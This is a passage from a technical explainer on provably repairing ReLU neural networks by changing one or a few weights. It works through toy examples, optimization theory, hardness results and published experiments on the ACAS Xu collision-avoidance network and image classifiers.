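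Restarting from the original weights and making different choices can also work, depending on which choices vary. If each restart picks a different weight but still uses the smallest best change to it, the possible first steps are −8/15 for h₂, 8/15 for h₃ and 0.8 for its bias, and all three are dead ends. To succeed, a restart must also consider the other range in which a weight reaches its best count. This adds a step of 0.6 for h₂, so a random choice among the four steps succeeds one time in four, and ten restarts would all fail about 6% of the time.

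Another kind of restart first shifts the starting weights slightly. In the toy network, raising the weight into h₂ by 0.05 is enough to avoid the dead end. The step up to 0.6 then has size 0.55, while correcting N(1.5) takes a step of at least 0.583, so greedy repair takes the successful route. Any shift above 1/30 in this weight alone has the same effect, provided the shift doesn't satisfy a constraint by itself. Such a small shift works because the two step sizes are nearly equal, which may not be the case in a larger network.

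Changing two weights in each step deals with the missing move directly. For a pair of weights in the same layer, each inequality allows one side of a line in a plane whose axes are the two changes. The task is to find the point that satisfies the most constraints. For Δ₂ and Δ₃, the toy specification requires

0.6 ≤ Δ₂ ≤ 1 and 8/15 ≤ Δ₃ − Δ₂ ≤ 2/3.

These two strips overlap in a parallelogram, and its corner at Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 17/15 is the repair found above.

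Searching pairs of weights takes far more computation than searching single weights. A layer with 2,500 weights has about 3.1 million pairs. Apart from special cases, a best point for a pair lies where two boundary lines cross, and 30,000 lines can have about 450 million crossings. Checking every crossing for every pair would mean examining roughly 1.4 × 10¹⁵ points per step, compared with 75 million intervals for a single-weight step.

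Other fields reduce the computation needed to search over pairs by trying only some of them. In *Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (2015), Wright describes sequential minimal optimization, Platt's procedure for training support vector machines, a kind of classifier. In Platt's form of the problem, a linear equation ties the variables together. The procedure greedily picks two variables at a time and changes them so that the equation still holds. A repair program could likewise try only promising pairs, such as two weights with opposite effects on a constraint that is about to fail.

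Repair that changes two weights at a time can also get stuck. If a key point requires three outputs to be at least 0 and all three are −1, changing two final-layer weights still leaves at least one output wrong.

### Minimizing the total violation

One could measure the size of the failures instead of counting them. The violation of a constraint is the amount by which the output misses its allowed range, and V is the sum of all violations, so a full repair has V = 0. The toy network starts with violations of 0.3 at x = 0.5 and 0.8 at x = 1.5, which gives V = 1.1.

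This change adds little computation. When one weight changes by δ, each violation is a convex, piecewise-linear function of δ, and so is their sum. The slope of the sum changes only at the endpoints of the intervals, which the sweep already sorts. A similar sweep can find the minimum in O(n log n) time by adding up slopes instead of counting intervals.

In the toy network, V breaks the tie in favor of raising the weight into h₃ by 8/15, which brings V to 0.3. Lowering the weight into h₂ by 8/15 would bring V only to about 0.567, because it makes the error at x = 0.5 worse. The method therefore raises the weight into h₃ and then stops. Raising the weight into h₂ by a small amount t would now reduce the violation at x = 0.5 by 0.5t but add 1.5t at x = 1.5. Lowering it would increase the violation at x = 0.5. Neither the weight into h₃ nor h₃'s bias affects N(0.5). So no single-weight change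 can reduce V below 0.3, even though raising both weights by t would reduce it by 0.5t.

This is a known weakness of coordinate descent, the general method of minimizing a function by changing one variable at a time. A short example is

f(x, y) = |x + y| + 3|x − y|.

At (1, 1), f equals 2. If x changes by t, f becomes |2 + t| + 3|t|, which is at least 2 + 2|t|, and the same holds for y. So changing either variable alone increases f. But decreasing both together from (1, 1) to (0, 0) steadily lowers f to its minimum, 0.

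The graph of f is a valley that runs diagonally between the two axes, with a sharp crease along the bottom. *A Primer on Coordinate Descent Algorithms* (Shi, Tu and colleagues, 2016) makes such a valley by rotating the graph of |x| + 2|y|. After a rotation of 45 degrees, coordinate descent gets stuck at every point on the crease except the minimum. After a rotation of only 18 degrees, it can still move downhill along the x-axis, and it finds the minimum. The two functions have the same shape and differ only in how they align with the variables. In a network, each variable is one weight, so the outcome depends on how the network's computation happens to be divided among the weights.

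*Discrete graphical models* (2020) explains this using subgradients. At a crease, a convex function has many supporting slopes instead of one, and each is a subgradient. Coordinate descent stops when, for each variable, some subgradient has a zero component for that variable, but a minimum requires a single subgradient whose components are all zero. A smooth function has only one slope at each point, so the two conditions are equivalent.

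Sharp corners are less of a problem when each involves only one variable, as in a penalty on the size of each weight change, but each violation at a key point depends on many weights. *A generic coordinate descent solver for nonsmooth convex optimization* (2018) covers this case, in which a linear map couples the variables inside a non-smooth function, and states that a naive method does not converge to a minimizer.

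The problem also occurs in functions with a unique minimum. *Pathwise coordinate optimization* (2007) reports it for the fused lasso, a regression method that penalizes differences between neighbouring coefficients. In an example with 100 coefficients, coordinate descent left two neighbours stuck at −0.69 when their best value was −1.05. The paper's remedy is to move a neighbouring pair as a single variable for one step, a kind of move the toy repair lacks.

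How the method breaks ties also matters here. In the toy network, every Δ₃ from 8/15 to 2/3 gives the same V of 0.3. The smallest choice, 8/15, puts N(1.5) at the edge of its allowed range, so the weight into h₂ has no room to move. Choosing 2/3 puts N(1.5) at 0, and the weight into h₂ can then rise by 2/15 before N(1.5) falls to −0.2. If the method keeps alternating between the two weights and always moves the weight into h₃ to the top of its best range, it reaches V = 0 in five rounds. Half of these moves do not reduce V, because raising the weight into h₃ only makes room for the weight into h₂ to rise.

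Choosing the middle of the range every time also works in the toy network, but takes nine rounds. *Convergence of Some Convex Message Passing Algorithms to a Fixed Point* (2024) shows that a midpoint rule can cycle when coordinate descent is applied to the maximum of several affine functions. This would correspond to reducing the worst violation instead of the total. The paper's convergence proof uses a different rule, which ignores the affine functions that do not depend on the variable being changed.

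### What squaring the violations would do

Squaring each violation before adding removes the sharp creases. The resulting function is convex and smooth, so if no single-weight change can reduce it, all its derivatives are zero and it is at its minimum. The method can no longer get stuck at a point like the one where V = 0.3.

In the toy network, the first step again raises the weight into h₃ by 8/15 and leaves a violation of 0.3 at x = 0.5. The next step raises the weight into h₂. Raising it by t gives a total of

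(0.3 − 0.5t)² + (1.5t)²,

which is smallest at t = 0.06. This cuts the violation at 0.5 to 0.27 and creates one of 0.09 at 1.5. Raising the weight into h₃ by 0.06 removes the new violation. Each such round reduces the remaining violation at 0.5 by a tenth, so after k rounds it is 0.3 × 0.9ᵏ. The weights approach Δ₂ = 0.6 and Δ₃ = 17/15, the same repair as before.

The single-weight steps never fully satisfy the constraints. It takes 55 rounds, or 110 steps, to bring the violation below 0.001, and even then the constraint at 0.5 still fails slightly. A simple fix is to aim slightly inside the allowed range. If the method aims for N(0.5) ≤ −0.81, it satisfies the original limit of −0.8 after 33 rounds. The repair still changes only two weights, though it changes them many times.

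Smoothness alone is not enough to guarantee convergence in general. Shi and colleagues give a guarantee for functions that are convex, continuously differentiable and strictly convex in each variable. Squared violations alone are not strictly convex in each variable, because they are flat wherever every constraint holds. Wright describes training support vector machines by minimizing the squared violations plus a small penalty on the squared size of the weights, and reports that other researchers solve this problem by coordinate descent. A similar penalty on the weight changes would make the repair problem strictly convex, but it would also pull the solution back towards the original weights, so some constraints might narrowly fail.

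Squaring has another drawback when no full repair exists, because it spreads the error over many constraints. Suppose nine constraints require δ ≤ 0, one requires δ ≥ 1, and each violation equals the distance from δ to the nearest allowed value. The sum of squares, 9δ² + (1 − δ)², is smallest at δ = 0.1, where all ten constraints fail. Using the original count instead gives δ = 0, which satisfies nine. Minimizing squared violations therefore has a different objective from greedy repair, and would work better as a way to continue when greedy repair gets stuck than as a replacement for the count.

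### How hard the best repair is to find

Some of these failures belong to greedy repair, and others come from the problem itself. For one layer of the frozen network, every constraint is a set of linear inequalities in the weight changes, so the full problem is to find a vector δ with

Aδ ≤ b.

The matrix A has one column for each weight in the layer. Single-weight repair uses one column at a time.

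If some δ satisfies all the inequalities, a linear program can find one in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The toy dead end is therefore computationally easy, and greedy repair fails on it only because it searches one weight at a time.

When no δ satisfies every inequality, finding one that satisfies as many as possible is called the maximum feasible subsystem problem. *On the Maximum Feasible Subsystem Problem, IISs and IIS-hypergraphs* (Amaldi, Pfetsch and Trotter, 2002) summarizes the known theoretical results. The problem is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm solves every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. A polynomial-time algorithm can always satisfy at least half as many inequalities as the best δ, but unless P = NP, none can guarantee a count arbitrarily close to the best.

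The factor of two is easy to achieve but of little use here. If a direction in weight space changes the left side of every inequality, moving far enough along it satisfies every inequality whose left side falls, and moving far enough the opposite way satisfies the rest. One of these two moves therefore satisfies at least half of the inequalities. But the ACAS Xu network met between 88.5% and 99.6% of its constraints before repair. And where an output must lie between two limits, moving that far may satisfy only one limit at each key point, which corrects none of the key points.

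For a network that starts this close to its specification, the number of remaining violations is the more informative measure. Amaldi and Kann (1995) show in *On the approximability of some NP-hard minimization problems for linear systems* that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the minimum number of violations within any constant factor. For example, no such algorithm can guarantee a repair that leaves at most a hundred times as many violations as the best possible one.

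They also prove that, even when a system of inequalities has a solution, finding one with the fewest nonzero variables is NP-hard, and again no constant-factor approximation is achievable in polynomial time unless P = NP. In repair, a nonzero variable is a weight that changes, so this is the problem of finding a full repair that changes the fewest weights. *Exact and Approximate Sparse Solutions of Linear Equations* examines a similar problem in practice, with equations instead of inequalities, and finds that an exact search can solve only very small instances, or instances whose best solution has some favourable property.

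These results describe the worst case over all linear systems, and a trained network may well be easier. But they apply to at least one form of repair, changing the final layer of a two-label network. This amounts to designing a linear classifier whose features are the last hidden units. Amaldi and Kann discuss linear classifiers as a special case, and disprove a conjecture that a polynomial-time algorithm could design them with close to the minimum number of features. So a fast method for finding the smallest set of weights to change would have to use some property specific to trained networks.

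### When greedy selection has a guarantee

Even when a problem is hard, a greedy method may come provably close to the best result under extra conditions. The best-known condition is submodularity, or diminishing returns. For a set S of weights in one layer, let F(S) be the largest number of constraints that one can satisfy by changing only weights in S. F is submodular if adding a weight to a small set always raises F by at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one.

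If F is submodular, choosing k weights greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest improvement that any k weights could give. At each step, adding all k weights of the best set to the current choice would close the whole gap between the current count and the best one. Because returns diminish, at least one of those weights would close at least 1/k of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice does at least as well. After k choices, at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the original gap remains, which is less than 1/e of it.

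The argument also works under a weaker condition. If the best single weight always closes at least γ/k of the gap, for some γ between 0 and 1, greedy selection achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best improvement, which is about 39% when γ = 0.5. *Submodular meets Spectral* (2011) studies greedy algorithms for selection problems of this type, including subset selection and sparse approximation.

Sotoudeh and Thakur do not prove either condition for network repair, and neither can hold for every network. In the two-output example, changing one final-layer weight does not satisfy the key point, but changing two, one for each output, does. Returns therefore grow instead of diminishing, and γ is 0. A particular network, such as ACAS Xu, might still have a useful γ, but showing that would take a proof or measurements on that network.

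Even then the guarantee would not apply to greedy repair as it stands, because F is defined with all the weights in S optimized together. In the toy network, F has diminishing returns because the weight into h₂ adds one satisfied constraint, and the weight into h₃ and its bias add one between them. A method that chose the weight into h₃ first, then added the weight into h₂ and solved for both again, would find the full repair in two rounds. Greedy repair chooses the same first weight but then stops, because it holds that weight at 8/15 while trying the others.

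Solving again for the best count takes much more computation as the set of chosen weights grows, because the number of points to check increases roughly as nᵏ for k weights. Minimizing the total violation V over those weights is much easier. This is a linear program with only a few weight changes to find, and it reaches V = 0 whenever the chosen weights can satisfy every constraint. But to choose the next weight in a layer of 2,500, the method would have to solve about 2,500 of these programs, one for each candidate, whereas layer repair solves a single larger program for all the weights at once.

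## What changes when the repair is copied into an ordinary network

Greedy repair produces a frozen network, and the repair's guarantees hold only for that network. Many users would prefer an ordinary ReLU network, because it runs on standard software and its output has no jumps. The obvious way to get one is to copy the repaired value weights into the original network and discard the activation weights.

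Copying the repair into an ordinary network can undo it, because changing a weight before a ReLU can also move the point where the unit switches on. In the earlier example, doubling the weight into h₃ moved its switching point from x = 1 to x = 0.5.

### A repair that fails and one that survives

The two-weight repair of the toy network adds 0.6 to the weight into h₂ and 17/15 to the weight into h₃. In the frozen network, this gives N(0.5) = −0.8 and N(1.5) = −0.2, which satisfies both constraints. When the repair is copied into the ordinary network, h₃ becomes ReLU(32x/15 − 1), which is active for every x above 15/32, or about 0.47. At x = 0.5, h₃ now adds 1/15 to the output, so N(0.5) rises to about −0.733. This exceeds the upper limit of −0.8, so the first constraint fails. N(1.5) is still −0.2.

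In an ordinary network, no choice of these two weights, a (into h₂) and c (into h₃), satisfies both constraints. If h₃ is off at 0.5, then c is at most 2 and a must be at least 1.6, but the second constraint, N(1.5) ≥ −0.2, then requires c to be at least 32/15. If h₃ is on at both points, the output is (c − a)x − 1. The first constraint then requires c − a to be at most 0.4, and the second requires it to be at least 8/15.

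The one-weight repair of the region specification has the same effect when copied into an ordinary network. It lowers the weight into h₂ from 1 to 0.8, and 0.8x is positive exactly when x is, so no switching point moves. But this depends on h₂ having a single input and no bias. With a bias, the switching point would move. With several inputs, changing one weight would tilt the boundary between on and off, and the hidden units of ACAS Xu have 5 or 50 inputs each.

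A copied repair is safe if every hidden unit is on or off at the same inputs as before, because the copied network and the frozen one then compute the same numbers layer by layer. The existing key points are enough to test this. On one piece of a region, with the pattern fixed, the number each unit receives is an affine function of the input, so if it has the right sign at every corner, it has the right sign throughout the piece. A copied network that fails the test may still meet the specification, but the old proof no longer covers it.

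One of the three greedy repairs of ACAS Xu changed only the final layer. No ReLU follows that layer, so the repair must still work when copied into an ordinary network. The other two repairs each changed five weights in the layer before the last ReLU, so copying either one could move the switching boundaries of at most five units. The published results cover only the frozen networks, so they don't show how much damage this would do.

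### What staying frozen costs

Keeping the frozen network preserves the guarantee but leaves jumps in the output. With the two-weight repair, the toy network's output is −1.6 at x = 1 and about −0.467 just to its right. At this border, the activation copy of h₃ receives zero but the value copy receives 17/15, all of which is added to the output as soon as the unit switches on. In a collision-avoidance network, two almost identical situations could therefore get very different scores.

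An ordinary ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot reproduce such a jump exactly. One could replace the jump with a steep ramp, but that requires extra units and changes the outputs along the ramp. REASSURE, a repair method by Fu and Li, also adds units to keep the function continuous. It attaches a correction to each faulty linear region and fades it out beyond the region's edge. When Tao and colleagues used it to repair 500 regions of a digit-recognition network, the network grew from 150,210 parameters to about 318 million and took a minute to process one image.

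A frozen network with few changed weights is far smaller, since it stores only the original weights and the changes. Changing a weight in either of the last two layers adds almost no computation. A change in the first layer adds more because its effects spread. In ACAS Xu, such a change alters one unit in the first hidden layer, then possibly all 50 units in each of the next five layers. By a rough count, the program then needs up to about 10,000 multiplications per input on top of the usual 13,000.

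### Finding the best single change without freezing

For a finite list of input points, one can directly compute the best change to one weight in an ordinary network. *Minimal Modifications of Deep Neural Networks using Verification* (Goldberger, Adi and colleagues, 2020) fixes an input and builds a second ReLU network whose inputs are the weight changes in one layer. Its output is what the modified network would compute for that input. If only one weight may change, the second network has a single input δ, so its output is a continuous, piecewise-linear function of δ.

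The earlier sweep still works for a weight just before the last ReLU. As δ increases, the receiving unit's output either never falls or never rises, and the network's output moves along a straight line. Since the set of allowed outputs is convex, the acceptable values of δ form one interval, and the search takes O(n log n) time for n points.

A weight in an earlier layer affects several later units, which can push the output in opposite directions. For example, suppose the output depends on δ as

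ReLU(δ) − 2 ReLU(δ − 1).

As δ increases, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then falls. If the output must lie between 0.25 and 0.5, the acceptable values of δ form two separate intervals, 0.25 to 0.5 and 1.5 to 1.75. The sweep can handle this if it merges touching intervals from the same point, so that it does not count the point twice.

An ordinary network can produce far more pieces than the frozen network. For a first-layer weight in ACAS Xu, there are 250 hidden units in later layers. If each unit bends the output about once as δ varies, 30,000 points produce roughly 7.5 million pieces for that one weight, compared with 30,000 intervals in the frozen network. In the worst case, the number of pieces can grow much faster with depth.

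### Why this does not cover whole regions

With a region specification, the corners themselves move when the weight changes. Take the toy requirement −0.8 ≤ N(x) ≤ −0.4 on [0.5, 1.5], and raise the weight into h₃ by 0.2 in the ordinary network. At the old key points the outputs are

N(0.5) = −0.5, N(1) = −0.8 and N(1.5) = −0.7,

and all three are allowed. But h₃ now switches on at x = 5/6, where the output is about −0.833. The violation lies at a corner that did not exist when the program listed the key points.

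For a change δ between 0 and 1, the new corner is at 1/(1 + δ) and the output there is −1/(1 + δ), which is not linear in δ. In a deeper network, one change can move many borders and make regions appear or vanish. The list of conditions then depends on δ, which is the unknown.

Moving borders can also allow repairs that freezing rules out. In the ordinary network, raising the same weight by any amount from 0.25 to 0.4 repairs the whole interval, because the output turns upwards before it falls below −0.8. In the frozen network, the corner stays at 1, and no change to this weight satisfies more than three of the four constraints.

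### Why repairing a whole layer is hard

Finding a repair of an ordinary network is NP-hard in general if all the weights in a layer may change, even when the repair only has to work for a list of points. Tao and colleagues note that this remains true when every activation function is a ReLU. The difficulty comes from choosing whether each unit is on or off at each point. Once these choices are fixed, the constraints are linear and a linear program can solve them. But if ten units could be either on or off at each of 100 points, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations.

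Goldberger and colleagues pass the problem to a neural network verifier, a program that either proves a property of a network or finds a counterexample. The verifier receives one copy of their second network for each point, so the problem grows with every point added, and verification is NP-complete. Sotoudeh and Thakur report that this method could repair only three points of an ACAS Xu network, even after running for a few days. Their linear program for the frozen version handled more than 150,000 key points in under thirty seconds.

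### Repairs that keep the network ordinary

The simplest way to avoid the problem is to change only the final layer, provided it has no activation function. No switching point can then move, so the frozen and ordinary networks produce the same outputs, and a linear program can find the smallest repair of that layer. But the final layer can only recombine what the hidden units already compute. Meeting the toy point specification this way requires lowering the output weight of h₂ by 0.6 and raising that of h₃ by 3.4, a total change of 4, compared with about 1.73 for the frozen repair.

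Tao and colleagues let earlier layers change but add constraints that hold the activation pattern fixed. For each unit at each specified point, the linear program requires the number entering the ReLU to stay on the chosen side of zero. Any solution is then a valid repair of the ordinary network and keeps its architecture. The program can change the weights of one layer together with the biases of that layer and all later ones, because these unknowns are never multiplied together.

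In the toy network, the crucial extra constraint keeps h₃ off at x = 0.5. Writing Δ₃ for the change to the weight into h₃ and Δ₄ for the change to its bias, the constraint is

0.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0.5.

The old repair violates the new constraint, giving a left side of 17/30. Raising the weight into h₂ by 0.6 and the weight into h₃ by 1.2, and lowering the bias of h₃ by 0.1, satisfies the new constraint and both original ones. The total change is 1.9, slightly more than in the frozen repair.

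| Version of the toy network | h₃ switches on at | N(0.5) | N(1.5) | N(2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Frozen, two weights changed | 1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.067 |
| Same two weights, copied | 0.469 | −0.733 | −0.2 | 0.067 |
| Ordinary, pattern held fixed | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ordinary, final layer changed | 1 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1.2 |

The three successful repairs agree at the specified points but not at x = 2, where the final-layer repair moves the output furthest from its original value.

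Holding the pattern fixed can rule out every repair even when one exists. Tao and colleagues give an example with three points in one linear region whose required outputs do not lie on a straight line. Frozen repair fails in this example because the points must stay in that region. Their own method also fails if it keeps the original pattern, but it finds a repair when it takes the pattern for one of the points from a different reference input.

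For a region specification, their method forces each specified polytope into a single linear region, so that checking the polytope's own corners is enough. In one of their examples, a network must output between 0 and 0.4 for every x from 1.5 to 3, but a border between linear regions crosses the interval at x = 2. Correcting only the two ends leaves an output of 0.532 at x = 2. The method first moves the border to x = 3, then changes the output layer to correct the ends, which also corrects everything between them.

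Since this avoids listing linear regions, it also works in more than two dimensions. Tao and colleagues divided the valid input space of an ACAS Xu network into 27,600 five-dimensional simplices (the five-dimensional counterpart of triangles). In 102 seconds they found a repair that provably satisfies all five applicable safety properties. However, the repaired network must be affine on each simplex, and the original probably has far more than 27,600 linear regions, so the repair could remove much of the network's finer behaviour while still satisfying the properties. They report no drawdown for this repair.

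They did measure side effects when repairing three digit-recognition networks on 100 foggy images. Drawdown was 1.3 to 2.7 percentage points with their method and 2.1 to 9.6 with frozen layer repair. Generalization was higher with their method on all three networks, at 19 to 32 points compared with 7 to 23. Not all of this can be credited to the ordinary architecture, because their program could also change later biases and penalized changes in the outputs as well as in the weights, and the two methods repaired different layers in two of the three networks.

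Later work from the same group also uses linear programs. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) bounds the network's outputs as functions of the new weights, so that a linear program can choose weights whose bounds meet the specification. The paper applies this method to image classifiers and to BERT, a language model. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) guarantees correct labels for a chosen set of images, again without changing the architecture.

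One can also copy a greedy repair and check the result afterwards. For a two-dimensional specification, the program can find the linear regions of the copied network again and test their corners, which should take about as long as it did before the repair. In higher dimensions a verifier can do the check, though it may need far more time. Goldberger and colleagues suggest adding any input that fails the check to the list of points and repairing again, until the verifier finds no violations. In the toy network, however, this would never succeed if only the weights into h₂ and h₃ could change, so the repair would also have to change the bias of h₃ or another layer.

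## Experiments with one-weight and few-weight repair

In 2019 Sotoudeh and Thakur tested greedy repair on a single ACAS Xu network with about 13,000 weights. They picked out three features that seemed wrong in the plot of its advisories and wrote a specification for each. "Pockets" removes small areas of strong left and strong right from places where the network otherwise advises a weak turn. "Bands" removes the stripe of weak left behind the plane. "Symmetry" lowers the boundary between strong left and strong right so that the two sides match.

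All three specifications apply to the same two-dimensional slice, in which only the distance and angle to the other aircraft vary. Greedy repair changed five weights for each specification. Sotoudeh and Thakur then measured the share of constraints met on a second slice, which the repair had not used, where both aircraft flew 50 km/h faster.

| Specification | Slice | Met before | Met after | Violations removed |
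|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pockets | repaired | 99.6% | 99.994% | about 98.5% |
| Pockets | faster | 99.3% | 99.7% | about 57% |
| Bands | repaired | 99.6% | 99.98% | about 95% |
| Bands | faster | 99.7% | 99.8% | about 33% |
| Symmetry | repaired | 88.5% | 97.0% | about 74% |
| Symmetry | faster | 88.9% | 95.6% | about 60% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it and shows the net fall in violations. It is more informative than the share of constraints met, because the unrepaired network already meets 99.6% of the constraints in two of the specifications. With 30,000 key points, for example, Pockets would go from about 120 violations to 2, Bands from 120 to 6, and Symmetry from 3,450 to 900.

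On the faster slice, the repairs for Pockets and Symmetry removed more than half of the violations. The true reduction for Bands could be anywhere from almost nothing to 57%, because both of its percentages are rounded to one decimal place.

The plots match the counts, with the faulty areas mostly gone from the repaired slice after five changes. Under Pockets, a stray area of strong left also disappeared from the faster slice after the first weight change. Each step took an average of 23.6 seconds for Pockets, 15.9 for Bands and 4.7 for Symmetry, so five steps took two minutes at most.

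### A new fault on the faster slice

The Symmetry repair also created a fault on the faster slice, where the network's advice in a small area changed from weak left to strong right. Sotoudeh and Thakur report this and say that the method is not a "silver bullet".

The share of constraints met on that slice rose from 88.9% to 95.6% even though the new fault appeared there, so the repair would have looked like a success from the percentages alone. Sotoudeh and Thakur saw the fault because they plotted the slice, but nobody can plot all five dimensions at once, so similar faults at other speeds could easily go unnoticed.

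Changing five of 13,000 weights produced new wrong advice on a slice outside the specification. This is direct evidence against the strongest form of the hypothesis behind small repairs.

### Limits of the ACAS Xu test

None of the three repairs fully met its specification, so none is proven correct on the whole slice. The theorem about corners still guarantees correct output, but only in linear regions whose corners all pass.

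The percentages also count key points, not area, so removing 98.5% of the violations may remove more or less than 98.5% of the faulty area.

Sotoudeh and Thakur ran no other repair method on these specifications, so the results don't show whether fine-tuning on the same key points would have done better or worse, or how much of the success is due to changing one weight at a time. They first compared their methods with fine-tuning in 2021, when they had moved on to repairing whole layers.

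The 2019 paper tests generalization on one extra slice per specification, from the same network and at only slightly higher speeds. It does not test drawdown broadly either. For example, it does not report how often the repaired network gives the same advice as the original on random inputs from all five dimensions.

### Choosing what to change by its gradient

Greedy repair calculates the best change to every weight it searches. Several other methods avoid this work by using the gradient to find the most influential weights or units and changing only those. The gradient measures how strongly a small change to each weight or unit would affect the error.

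Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, apply this idea to units instead of weights. Their tool, nRepair, works with DeepPoly, a verifier that calculates bounds on a network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. The procedure is as follows:

1. Ask the verifier to prove that the network has the required property throughout the region.
2. If the proof fails, cut the region in half and try each half separately, until no further cut is possible.
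3. In each region that still fails, find an input that breaks the property, and pick the unit whose output has the largest gradient for that input.
4. Replace the unit's output with a constant, shifted from its current value in the direction that reduces the error.
5. Run the verifier again, and repeat the last two steps if the proof still fails.

The tool may change at most 5% of the units, and each unit at most 50 times. It produces a set of repaired networks, one for each faulty region. A gate sends each input in a faulty region to the matching repaired network and all other inputs to the original network.

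Dong and colleagues tested nRepair on 36 cases in which an ACAS Xu network broke a safety property. It repaired 98.5% of the faulty regions and changed about three of the 300 hidden units in each. Each case took roughly six minutes, nearly all of it spent on verification. On image classifiers, the success rate was about 95% for handwritten digits and 97% for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Unlike greedy repair, nRepair gives a proof with each success, covering a region in all the input dimensions.

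The evidence on side effects is mixed. For ACAS Xu, Dong and colleagues drew 10,000 test inputs per case from the region that the property covers, and kept only those on which the original network already satisfied the property. The repaired networks gave the same advice as the original on 97.5% of these inputs on average, and on 91.7% in the worst case. *SpecRepair* (2021), which presents a rival method, reports accuracies of 83.9% and 85.1% for nRepair on two ACAS Xu networks, compared with 99.1% and 98.7% for its own method.

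Setting a unit to a constant is drastic because the unit stops responding to the input. In the toy network, holding h₂ at 0.6 gives an output of −0.6 for every x from 0.5 to 1, which satisfies the region specification. But if the change applied everywhere, N(0) would fall from 0 to −0.6 and N(2) would rise from −1 to 0.4.

Dong and colleagues measured this effect by removing the gate from the repaired image classifiers, so that a repair meant for inputs near one image applied to every image. The table gives the resulting accuracy as a share of the original network's accuracy.

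| Hidden layers | Handwritten digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.7% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 75.4% |
| 7 | 65.5% | 60.4% |

Dong and colleagues conclude that a local repair works globally only in simple networks. Depth may not be the only reason, because repairs changed about 14 units on average in the deepest digit network but only about three in the shallowest. Changing about 14 of its 700 units reduced the deepest network's accuracy by a third. Greedy repair has no gate, so its changes apply to every input, but changing single weights may be less drastic than changing units.

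### Searching with a score instead of a count

Arachne, the tool presented in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sohn, Kang and Yoo, 2019), also starts from gradients, but then adjusts the chosen weights together. It considers only the final layer's weights and first keeps those with the largest gradients on the faulty inputs. It then multiplies each remaining weight by its input to measure how much the weight contributes to the output. Finally, it selects every weight that no other candidate beats on both gradient size and contribution.

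To find new values for these weights, Arachne uses particle swarm optimization. The program keeps a swarm of candidate repairs, each a list of new values. In every round, each candidate moves by a partly random amount towards the best repair it has found so far and the best that the whole swarm has found. The program scores a repair by

(fixed + 1) / (L_faulty + 1) + (kept + 1) / (L_correct + 1).

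Here "fixed" is the number of faulty inputs that the network now gets right, and "kept" is the number of previously correct inputs that it still gets right. L_faulty is the network's loss on the faulty inputs and L_correct is its loss on the previously correct ones, both computed with the loss function used in training.

Unlike greedy repair's count, this score rises when a wrong output moves closer to the right answer, because the loss falls. At the start, the loss is usually larger on the faulty inputs than on the correct ones, so breaking a correct input lowers the score by a little more than fixing a faulty one raises it.

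In Sohn and colleagues' main result, Arachne reduced the most frequent type of error in a CIFAR-10 classifier by 27.5% without additional training data. They also found that its repairs disturbed other behaviour less than retraining did. They present it as a stopgap until someone can retrain the network properly. Arachne works from a list of examples and does not guarantee how the repaired network behaves on other inputs. Because its search is random, two runs can produce different repairs.

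Both tools assume that the gradient can identify good weights to change. Banerjee (2024), in *Budgeted Gradient Descent*, tested this assumption on two networks that classify handwritten digits: AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and a smaller network with three fully connected layers. For each image a network misclassified, Banerjee took the 100 weights with the largest gradients and changed them one at a time, starting from the original network each time. Banerjee found no clear relationship between a weight's rank and how well the network performed after the change. Among the changes that corrected the image, those to the 90th-ranked weight gave the highest test accuracy in AlexNet, while those to the top-ranked weight gave the highest in the smaller network.

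This result is evidence for trying every weight, as greedy repair does, rather than trusting the ranking. But it does not directly test greedy repair, because each weight received a fixed update calculated from its gradient and curvature. The best possible change to the same weight might have done better.

### Solving for one or two weights exactly

*Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (Cohen and Stricman, 2022) lets one or two weights of an ordinary ReLU network vary, keeps the others fixed, and uses Z3 to find values for which the network satisfies the specification on every input in a region. The method does not use the gradient or freeze the network. Without freezing, Z3 has to handle switching points that depend on the unknown weights. In the worst case, the computation grows doubly exponentially with the number of variables.

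The experiments use two tiny networks, one with 22 weights and biases and the other with 162. Both sort points in a plane into two classes. Each specification requires the network to give one label to every point in a diamond-shaped region around a given point. To preserve existing behaviour, Cohen and Stricman also require the repaired network to classify a minimum number of training points correctly. They try several minimums and report the most accurate repair.

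The comparison method is a retraining loop. It checks the network with a solver, adds 200 points from the specified region and 200 from the original training data, and trains again, up to 20 times. The table gives the best accuracies, averaged over training points, test points and, for both networks, extra points labelled by the original network. A dash means this experiment did not include the search.

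| Network | Specification | Before | One weight | Two weights | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 weights | first | 99.5% | 86.9% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| 22 weights | second | 99.5% | 99.3% | – | 96.4% |
| 22 weights | both | 99.5% | 84.2% | 97.4% | 94.6% |
| 162 weights | first | 100% | 99.5% | – | 97.4% |
| 162 weights | second | 100% | 99.8% | – | 97.8% |
| 162 weights | both | 100% | – | 99.6% | 96.1% |

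Changing one weight was often enough, but not always. For the smaller network's first specification, the best one-weight repair met the specification but got 13% of the points wrong. Changing two weights reduced the error to 0.7%.

The comparison with retraining is biased toward the solver, because Cohen and Stricman took the best of dozens of trials for their own method but ran the retraining loop only once per specification. They acknowledge that the loop could be tuned further. The loop took at most a few tens of seconds. For the first specification of the smaller network, the solver took less than seven minutes in total to try every weight individually at six different minimums, but more than 25 hours to try pairs of weights at five.

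To reduce this work, Cohen and Stricman first repaired each specification of the larger network with single weights. They then built pairs only from the weights in the best of these repairs, which left 45 pairs instead of 13,041. For larger searches, they also suggest a stricter rule that drops every combination containing a weight that fails by itself.

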